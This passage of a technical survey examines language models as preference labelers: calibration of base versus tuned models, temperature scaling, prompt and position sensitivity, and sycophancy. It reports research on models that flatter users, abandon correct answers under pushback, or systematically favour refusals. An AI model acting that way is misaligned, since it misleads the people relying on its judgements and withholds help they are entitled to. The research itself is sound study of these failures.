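The best direct evidence on base and tuned models comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which compared six tuned open models with their base versions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It tested each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in its chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities on the answer letters.

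| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every pair, and most of the damage came from tuning rather than the chat format. But tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and the chat format added another 1.1. The Brier score, which takes accuracy into account, still got worse for all six. Because these are the developers' released models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from instruction tuning and how much from later stages.

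The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Tuning with the chat format less than doubled ECE for Llama 3.1 70B but multiplied it nearly sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B. A developer has to measure a tuned labeler's calibration rather than assume it is bad.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, also found that tuning raised the ECE of answer probabilities, for all three pairs of models they tested and on all three benchmarks. Mistral 7B's ECE on MMLU rose from 0.012 to 0.223, while its accuracy stayed at about 60%. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on school science questions rose only from 0.080 to 0.085.

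The two papers report different results for confidence stated in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that asking for a percentage gave worse calibration in the tuned version of every model, whereas Proskurina and colleagues found that the ECE of stated confidence was lower after tuning in six of nine cases. This is probably because Proskurina and colleagues asked each model only about the answer it had chosen. On the science questions, the base version of Llama was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. The tuned version was also right 82% of the time and stated 90%, which is closer to its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, and a model that tends to state high confidence does badly on the three wrong ones. Their test is more relevant to preference labeling, which needs low confidence in the worse response as much as high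 confidence in the better one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models rated an answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as their own, than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. The models' confidence in the four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

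A labeler that reads two responses inside a user's message mostly avoids this problem. The problem could return when the labeler writes out its reasoning, names a winner, and then has to say how sure it is, because the verdict is now in the labeler's own turn. Moving the verdict into a new user message before asking for a confidence score is an easy precaution, but nobody has tested it on preference labels, and the experiments used only questions with objective answers.

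### Overconfident judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied comparisons of responses instead of exam questions. They gave 14 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, the 350 pairs in JudgeBench. In each pair, one response is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error. They measured confidence by asking each model for a score and by counting its votes over ten samples. For eight of the models, they also used the probabilities of the answer tokens, as in the standard labeling procedure.

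GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time by that last method, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.345. If it was overconfident throughout, it gave its answers an average probability of about 0.98. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, was right 78% of the time, with an ECE of only 0.068. A labeler that reasons before answering can evidently return usable probabilities, unlike the one whose probabilities Bai and colleagues had to clamp in 2022.

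The exact figures call for some caution. Several models scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing, including Mistral-Nemo at 23%, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. If the scoring counted some malformed or inconsistent answers as errors, that would have inflated the ECE too. JudgeBench pairs are also hard by design, and overconfidence is usually worst on hard items. The test shows that tuned judges can be badly overconfident, but it included no base models, so it doesn't show whether their base versions would have done better.

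### What a temperature can repair

Suppose a labeler returns 0.98 for its preferred response on a large group of pairs, and is right on 80% of them. Its log-odds are log(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.89. Dividing by a temperature of 2.5 gives 1.56, and converting back to a probability gives 0.83. The table compares the 0.98 and 0.83 labels with a perfectly calibrated label and one that expresses no preference.

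| Label | Distance from 80% | Brier | Cross-entropy | Target score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.192 | 0.799 | 3.89 |
| 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.161 | 0.503 | 1.56 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 |

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the original label scores worse than a 50/50 label would. The rescaled label scores nearly as well as possible.

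Recalibrating by dividing the log-odds by a positive number doesn't change which response is preferred, because it can't change their sign. A developer who rounds to hard labels gets 1 either way, so recalibration gains nothing. With soft labels the gain can be large. If the labeler is wrong and the reward model learns its label, a policy with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the worse response by 49 before recalibration and by 4.7 after it.

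How much poor calibration matters depends on whether the labeler's errors follow a pattern. If they do, such as always preferring a refusal when the user mentions medicine, the reward model can learn the pattern, and rescaling the labels limits the damage. If the errors are scattered at random over pairs that the reward model treats as similar, they partly cancel out. In a hundred such pairs, eighty labels of 0.98 and twenty of 0.02 average 0.79, which gives a reward gap of 1.31. The rescaled labels average 0.70, which gives a gap of 0.83. In this case, rescaling only weakens a preference that was already correct. Soft labels did better than hard ones in *Constitutional AI*, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from calibration.

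Unlike clamping, temperature scaling also keeps strong and weak preferences apart. A temperature of 2.5 turns 0.7 and 0.999 into 0.58 and 0.94.

The temperature must be fitted to suitable data. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted one to general chat responses and applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat. Its ECE on MMLU fell only from 0.298 to 0.270, because few of the tokens in a chat response carry an answer. They reduced it to 0.125 by training a small extra component to predict a separate temperature for each token. Like a single temperature, this method never changes which token is most likely, though it can change which of two comparisons gets the higher confidence.

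Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures using multiple-choice questions and got better results. They picked four tuned models with poor calibration, so the starting figures are worse than a typical model's. They passed over the official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. They also tried calibration-aware fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model on questions and correct answers from the relevant subjects. The idea is that knowing more about a subject lowers a model's confidence in wrong answers far more than it raises its confidence in right ones.

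| Model | Original ECE | One temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration more than adjusting the temperature did, and it raised accuracy slightly. It also barely changed the models' preferences. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of response pairs, the rate at which each model favoured the preferred response rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Training harder for accuracy raised scores on the questions to as much as 85%, but undid some of the improvement in calibration.

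Temperature scaling can't repair some of the damage. Leng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also lowered the AUROC of stated confidence, making it a poorer guide to which answers were right. A single temperature keeps the confidences in the same order, so it can't undo this. It also can't correct a labeler that has the task backwards. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's toxicity ratings ran opposite to people's under one rubric, partly because the model interpreted the scale in reverse. More detailed guidelines helped substantially, as did training a few artificial tokens to put in the prompt while leaving the model itself unchanged.

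Other repairs need no access to the model's weights. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical correction that moves a judge's probabilities closer to human labels. Tian and colleagues had one model read the verdicts and explanations of several judges before deciding. With Qwen3-235B in that role, accuracy on JudgeBench was 86% and ECE was 0.064, compared with 80% and 0.108 for a majority vote. GPT-4o in the same role was no more accurate than it was alone, and slightly worse calibrated.

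A developer with both the base and tuned versions of a model may be able to use both. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues that uses a pretrained model's calibrated probabilities to guide the calibration of its tuned version. For preference labels, this would mean taking the choices from the tuned model and the confidence levels from the base model.

### What preference labels should match

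All of these measurements require questions with known correct answers. Harmlessness judgments have no such answers, and raters often disagree, so it isn't obvious what a label of 0.8 should be calibrated against.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal label for a pair as the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer response B. If 70% of raters prefer the explanation of why breaking into wifi is wrong (B) to the bare refusal, the ideal label is 0.7. A label of 1 matches the majority's preference but has a worse expected Brier score, 0.30 compared with 0.21 for a label of 0.7.

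Whether a labeler counts as overconfident depends on whether it is scored against the majority's choice or individual raters' votes. If a labeler gives its choice a probability of 0.7 on every pair where 70% of raters agree with it, it is perfectly calibrated to individual votes. But its choice is always the majority's, so it looks underconfident by 30 points when scored against the majority. Fitting a temperature to majority votes therefore produces labels that are too extreme if the aim is to reflect how people's preferences are split.

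Whether a label is well calibrated also depends on which raters it is compared with. If half the raters choose the explanation under Anthropic's older instructions and 90% choose it under the newer ones, a label of 0.9 is correct for the newer instructions but badly overconfident for the older ones. Tuning and rescaling can't determine which group the developer should match.

A label of 0.6 can also mean either that raters split 60 to 40 or that nearly all of them agree but the labeler doesn't know which response they prefer. More knowledge would move the label towards 0 or 1 in the second case but leave it at 0.6 in the first. Training pushes the reward model towards a reward gap of 0.41 in both cases, because the label is the same.

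Li and colleagues tested several ways to calibrate instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B as labelers of paired responses to general instructions. Gemma's raw answer probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. Rescaling them with a single temperature lowered the ECE to 0.083. Agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%, because a single temperature doesn't change which response gets the higher probability.

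They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning to state a probability p, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater preferred (B) and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer (B), the expected reward is highest at p = 0.7 rather than p = 1. ECE was 0.088, about the same as with a temperature, but agreement rose to 87.1%. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to ruin calibration, but it does when the reward favors correct answers without penalizing confident errors more than other errors.

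Their results also bear on how to spend a labeling budget. With 50,000 labels, labeling 50,000 pairs once each worked better than labeling 5,000 pairs ten times each. But the "raters" were Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to answer as different people. The experiment shows that a labeler can learn to match a distribution of preferences, but it is weaker evidence about whether that distribution resembles a human one.

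A developer who has real human votes needs few of them to fit a single temperature. Suppose the developer compares 500 of the labeler's 0.98 labels with one rater's choice each, and 80% match. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the right temperature is between roughly 2.4 and 3.3, and the corrected label is between 0.76 and 0.84. The votes should come from the raters and instructions that the developer wants the assistant to follow.

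### From exam questions to judgements of harm

Nearly all direct comparisons of base and tuned models use factual multiple-choice questions. A preference label also comes from the probabilities a model gives to answer letters, so tuning probably tends to sharpen those too. The amount of damage to calibration may differ, though, because MMLU questions have four options and a preference pair has two, and a temperature that suits one task can be wrong for another even in the same model.

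Tuning might damage calibration either more or less on questions about harmlessness than on other questions. Training a model on human preferences about harmlessness gives it more information about what raters want, which should make its choices more accurate and leave less room for overconfidence. But that training also most directly teaches the model to treat one kind of response as simply better, even where people disagree. Proskurina and colleagues say their results may not extend to safety-sensitive prompts, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether theirs extend to subjective tasks.

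Existing studies of preference labels each cover either a base model or tuned models. Bai and colleagues' 2022 calibration plot is for a base labeler, while Tian and colleagues and Li and colleagues studied tuned judges. A direct test would have the base and tuned versions of one model label the same pairs of potentially harmful responses. Researchers would collect several human votes on each pair and measure each version's calibration before and after fitting a temperature to it. If the tuned model chose better and fitting a temperature closed the calibration gap, there would be little reason to prefer base models as labelers for their more accurate probabilities.

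## Sensitivity to wording, order and examples

Labels are hard to trust if they change when a developer rewords the instructions or swaps the two responses. Both base and tuned models can have this kind of weakness. Base models often label near chance without examples in the prompt, and some studies have found tuned models more sensitive to paraphrase than the base models they came from.

### Four kinds of instability

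A label can depend on the wording of the instructions, the order of the responses, the worked examples in the prompt, and the required answer format.

Researchers measure sensitivity to wording by running the same items under several paraphrases of the prompt. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses the standard deviation of the resulting scores. If a labeler agrees with people on 72%, 70% and 68% of pairs under three wordings, its sensitivity is 2 points. A small standard deviation can hide many changes in individual labels. Two prompts that each give 70% agreement could produce different labels for as many as 60% of the pairs if their errors fell on different ones, so counting how many labels change is a stricter test.

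Researchers can test sensitivity to order by swapping the responses and counting the pairs on which the labeler picks the same position both times. They can test sensitivity to examples by replacing or reordering them and recording the change in accuracy. They can test sensitivity to answer format by collecting the verdict in two ways, for example once by letting the labeler write its answer and once by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers.

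The answer format can also affect measurements of the other kinds of sensitivity. Choi had Qwen3 8B judge whether products matched a search, before and after training it for that task. When the model wrote its answers, training seemed to make it more sensitive to wording, with the standard deviation rising from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the instruction used in training. When Choi compared answer probabilities instead, the standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. The differences are small, but formatting errors don't explain them, because the model almost always gave a valid answer. All of Choi's models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so it doesn't compare base models with tuned ones.

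### Llama 2 Base and Chat under paraphrase

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF, though on factual questions rather than preference labels. They paraphrased 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question twelve times, with the answers divided among one, two, three, four or six paraphrases.

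The researchers represented each answer as a point, placing answers with similar meanings close together. They then split the total variance of these points into variance among answers to the same paraphrase and variance between paraphrases. Their uncertainty ratio is

ρ = variance between paraphrases / total variance

Even a model whose answers don't depend on wording gets a ratio above zero, because random sets of answers differ a little from one another. Cox and colleagues put this baseline at 1/n, where n is the number of answers per paraphrase.

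| Paraphrases × answers to each | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The chat model has the higher ratio in every row, but the gap nearly disappears with six paraphrases. The formula may partly explain this pattern. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues add a tiny constant to the top of the fraction and twice that constant to the bottom, so a question that gets twelve identical answers has a ratio of exactly 50%. Suppose wording has no effect on a model's answers, but for half the questions all twelve answers are identical. If the reported ratio is an average over questions, this model would score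 about 33% with two paraphrases, twice the baseline, and 50% with six, the same as the baseline. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so repeated answers could account for part of the chat model's higher ratio.

Another of their results is stronger evidence that the chat model was more sensitive to paraphrase, because it doesn't depend on the ratio. They used AUROC to measure how well the variance of a model's answers predicted whether it was wrong. Spreading the twelve answers over six paraphrases instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% on TriviaQA and from 68.1% to 73.1% on Natural Questions. The base model's rose only from 87.5% to 88.1% and from 77.8% to 77.9%, so a single wording was enough to show how uncertain the base model was, but not the chat model.

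### Newer models

Tests of other, mostly newer, pairs of base and tuned models have given conflicting results. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measured sensitivity with an index from *POSIX* (2024), which tracks how much a response's probability changes when a paraphrase replaces the prompt. Conventional instruction tuning often made models more sensitive than their base versions, and did so for Llama 3 8B with every training dataset. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that tuned models were less sensitive than base models.

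*Say It Another Way* (2025) looked at accuracy instead and found no consistent pattern. On MMLU, one set of paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 2.2% in its base version and 0.3% in its tuned version. The accuracy of Falcon 7B, an older model, fell by 0.7% in its base version and rose by 2.1% in its tuned version.

Some of the conflict may come from measuring different things. Suppose a paraphrase moves a base model's label from 0.6 to 0.7, and tuning has multiplied the log-odds by 2.5. The same paraphrase then moves the tuned model's label from 0.73 to 0.89. A sensitivity index based on log-probabilities would tend to be higher for the tuned model, although neither model changed its choice. The difference matters for soft labels, where the target score gap moves by 1.10 instead of 0.44, but not for hard labels.

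*Represented but misread* (2026) comes closer to a test of labelers, because it asked base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 to judge who wrote a text. On average, tuning lowered d′, a measure of how well the models told authors apart that is zero at chance. But moving the question in front of the text changed the gap in d′ between the two versions by 0.30 on average, and the average size of the gap was only 0.43. Tuning lowered d′ under all three prompts tested in only 8 of 18 comparisons. A developer who compares a base labeler with a tuned one under a single prompt could easily pick the wrong one.

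### How wording affects judgements of harm

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one tuned judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark six assistants' responses to 400 harmful requests. Zhang wrote twelve prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in the response or give an overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

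The share of DeepSeek V3's responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Rewording alone, with the same structure and persona, shifted results by up to 20 percentage points. The third wording led to stricter judgments than the other two for most assistants in all four combinations of structure and persona, which looks like a consistent shift rather than random variation. One version of that wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

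Most of the shift came from copyright requests, where the share of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. The shared definition evidently didn't specify when a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful.

The effect on preference labels may be smaller, because a stricter prompt can change which response is preferred only if it penalises one more than the other, for example a partial answer more than a refusal. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was right.

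### Short and detailed instructions, examples and reasoning

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of responses per task, using the instruction-tuned PaLM 2 Large as the labeler. The short instructions essentially asked which response was better. The detailed instructions for summaries defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like guidelines for human raters. The table shows how often the labels matched human choices.

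| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Examples helped only with harmlessness. The harmlessness prompt had two, about embezzlement and ransomware. The more harmful response came second in one and first in the other, which avoids teaching the labeler to favour a position. On summaries, eight examples lowered agreement to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues also sampled the example for a one-example prompt ten times, and the best sample only matched the 76.1% they got without examples. They suggest that the labeler could already do the task and that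 the examples were a distraction.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most with short instructions. With detailed instructions and two examples, it lowered agreement on harmlessness from 71.6% to 69.2%. Many of the differences are about one percentage point, which is close to what chance could produce with samples of this size.

The harmlessness figures span less than three points, whereas examples can raise a base model's accuracy from chance to a useful level. This lower sensitivity is the clearest practical advantage of a tuned labeler, although Lee and colleagues did not test a base version of PaLM 2. Base models also require testing which examples to use and in what order. Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which reordering the examples substantially changed accuracy, even in very large models.

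### Response order

Lee and colleagues also measured position bias on summaries, by asking for each preference in both orders.

| PaLM 2 labeler | Picked the same position twice | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | First (94%) |
| Small | 21% | Second (91%) |
| Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) |

Position bias could explain much of the smallest labeler's poor agreement with people (62.7%, against 78.0% for the largest). If its averaged labels were right half the time on the 56% of pairs where position decided the choice, they were right on about 79% of the rest. The same calculation gives 84% for the largest labeler. The remaining pairs were probably easier, so these figures overstate the accuracy of both labelers, especially the smallest.

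Newer judges have position bias too, and its direction is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant overall preference for either position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time, although the order was random.

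Strong position bias can look like an inability to judge. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that picked the first response in over 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs. A statistical model that left out position ranked this judge 17th of 18 at telling better responses from worse ones. A base model that labels near chance may have the same problem. If it always gives (A) the higher probability, its hard labels will be right half the time, even if that probability rises when (A) is the better response. None of these position tests included a base model, so a developer should try both orders before concluding that a base model can't judge the pairs.

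Averaging the probabilities from the two orders removes the advantage of position but also pulls the label toward 0.5. Suppose a labeler would give the explanation in the wifi case 0.70 if it had no position bias, which is a log-odds of 0.85. Position adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The explanation then gets 0.91 when it comes first and 0.34 when it comes second, and the average is 0.63. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.85, which converts back to 0.70. This is exact only if position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount.

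### Consistency across a set of responses

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the consistency of 13 tuned judges without using human labels. Each of 650 questions had six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, giving 30 verdicts per question. The researchers calculated two scores:

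- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which swapping the order doesn't produce the opposite verdict.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

A judge can do well on IPI and badly on TOV. For example, it might prefer the explanation to the refusal, the refusal to the answer that names the break-in app, and that answer to the explanation, whichever order it sees each pair in. Its IPI is then 0, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Making them fit one requires reversing a preference, which changes the verdict in both orders, so TOV is 2.

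The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hard set is therefore closer to RLAIF, where one policy usually writes both responses.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | IPI, hard safety questions | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 0.268 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 0.286 | 6.7 |
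| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.221 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 8.9 |

Even the most consistent judge gave incompatible verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs. IPI doesn't show how many of these the swap caused, because the judges answered with some randomness and a verdict might have changed without a swap. Human annotators had an IPI of 0.332 on a sample of the hard set, but this includes disagreement between people, because different people judged the two orders of each pair.

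Feng and colleagues also compared judges trained specifically for evaluation with their "base" models. These base models are all instruction-tuned, including Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the comparison doesn't cover models that were only pretrained. It suggests that training an instruction-tuned model to judge usually makes it more consistent. Skywork-Critic's IPI on the hard set was 0.440, compared with 0.573 for the Llama model it came from, though one of the six specialised judges, JudgeLRM-3B, got worse.

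The judges' preferences also varied with the answer format. Feng and colleagues had the judges score each answer separately, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was the one each judge had chosen when comparing the pair. For GPT-5 Chat, the scores and choices agreed on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones. Equal scores probably explain part of the drop. Direct scoring, which one version of RLAIF uses, may therefore reward different responses from those the same labeler would choose in pairs.

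Without reasoning, most judges became less consistent, but a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved on the hard set. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judging without reasoning reduced the most extreme changes between the two orders. Written reasoning pushes labels toward the ends of the scale, so a changed verdict moves a label from near one end to near the other.

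### What averaging can remove

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the explanation to the refusal, so the ideal label is 0.70. A developer tries two wordings of the principle and both orders, and gets these labels in favour of the explanation:

| | Explanation first | Explanation second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Second wording | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

A single label could fall anywhere from 0.22 to 0.86. Averaging over the orders removes the effect of position, and averaging over the wordings gives 0.55. The remaining shortfall of 0.15 is a consistent bias towards refusals, which more averaging of the same kind won't correct.

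A developer with many pairs can get much of this benefit without labeling any pair twice by choosing the order and wording at random for each one, much as Bai and colleagues drew from 16 principles. Random wordings help only if their errors differ. If every version of the principle makes the labeler too strict about copyright, the average will also be too strict.

Using one rubric throughout can also make labels more consistent. Feng and colleagues had judges write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair, which lowered IPI by 16% and TOV by 11%. They concluded that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. However, a mistake in a fixed rubric affects every pair it is applied to.

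Averaging scores from repeated runs of the same prompt removes only random variation. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10 and pick the best. Averaging eight scores per response instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and accuracy on safety from 87.3% to 92.1%. Averaging three scores gave most of the improvement.

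Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, and averaging cut ties from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. If ties had been broken at random, with half resolved correctly, averaging would have raised accuracy only from about 82% to 84%. Preference labels based on probabilities rarely tie, so averaging them would probably help less than the reported figures suggest.

Lee and colleagues got the opposite result from pooling. Their labeler agreed with people on 78.0% of summaries when it wrote one line of reasoning, always taking the most probable next token. Averaging over 16 randomly sampled lines lowered agreement to 76.2% with the least randomness and 72.8% with the most. Using four samples instead of 16 made almost no difference, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling made the reasoning worse. By contrast, Lail and Markham's judge was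 about equally accurate at every level of randomness when it gave a single score.

The benefit and limits of pooling follow from a simple formula. If a labeler's judgements of a pair miss the ideal label by b on average and vary around their own mean with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of k independent judgements is

b² + σ²/k

With b = 0.15 and σ = 0.20, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.25 for one judgement and 0.17 for eight. Adding more judgements cannot bring it below 0.15. For a fixed budget, labeling more pairs is often better than repeating labels, as Li and colleagues found.

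A developer can identify which kind of instability a labeler has by rerunning identical prompts, then swapping the order of the two responses, then changing the wording. A labeler that favors refusals could still give consistent labels in all three tests, so the developer has to compare its labels with human votes to detect that bias.

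## Sycophancy and other cues that labelers follow instead of harm

A labeler can prefer the same response however the question is worded and whichever response comes first, yet base that preference on something other than harm. The best-studied example is sycophancy, which means favouring what a person in the conversation believes or wants to hear over what is correct or better. Labelers can also favour text that is long, sounds confident or resembles their own writing.

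### How a user's opinion enters a label

Suppose the user who wants to break into a neighbour's wifi adds, "I don't see anything wrong with it, since she'd never notice." Response (A) explains why it is wrong, and response (B) agrees that it's fine. The labeler's input includes this remark. Without it, the labeler would have given (A) a label of 0.70, a log-odds of 0.85. If the remark lowers the log-odds by one, the label falls to 0.46. The reward model then learns to score agreement slightly above the objection, and if this happens on many pairs, the policy learns to agree with users.

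Most research on sycophancy measures whether assistants change their own answers to please the user, but a model that does this can still judge other models' responses fairly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares the two roles, using posts from people who ask whether they behaved badly. Models judged each post as independent evaluators and also replied to its writer. When Claude had found the writer at fault as an evaluator, its reply took the writer's side 27.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude never shifted in the other direction. A labeler's role is closer to the evaluator's, so measurements of assistants probably overstate how sycophantic the same models would be as labelers. The comparison covered assistants such as Claude and GPT-5, not base models.

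### The dispute over its origin

Early studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and that RLHF neither added to nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters. It grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. But the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

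Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. They found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response, so training a policy to satisfy them can reward agreeing with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' choices between models, and in choices made by Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. All three models used as graders rated the preferred responses as more agreeable on average than the rejected ones, but they agreed only moderately about which individual responses were inappropriately agreeable.

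Even when human preferences reward a model for agreeing with users, they may not be the main reason it agrees. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. Another measures how often it picks the option that matches the user's opinion from a choice of two, so 50% is neutral. The third measures flattering or overly gentle replies to people seeking advice. The table averages the three models' scores.

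| Benchmark | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattering advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues also found that the chosen responses in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, which fits the earlier findings. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during instruction tuning as during preference training, and the most sycophantic datasets were from instruction tuning. Assistants already trained on preferences wrote many of those examples, so human preferences may still have had an indirect influence.

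For a developer choosing a labeler, whether the finished model is sycophantic matters more than which training stage made it so. The tuned models were clearly more sycophantic than their base versions on opinions and advice, which are closer to judgements of harm than factual questions are. But the base models also shared the user's opinion 72% of the time, so they were not neutral either.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

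Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the log-odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one.

Every base model deferred to claims that a professor or the user favored an option. Each base model and its tuned descendant were compared on which of two sentences was more persuasive, for example a professor's claim or an unreliable stranger's, and they agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of saying that a professor endorsed it. Beyond the effect of the mention, a professor's or the user's opinion moved base models by about one unit of log-odds. Tuning raised this additional effect to between two and four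 units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the Llama 3.1 family.

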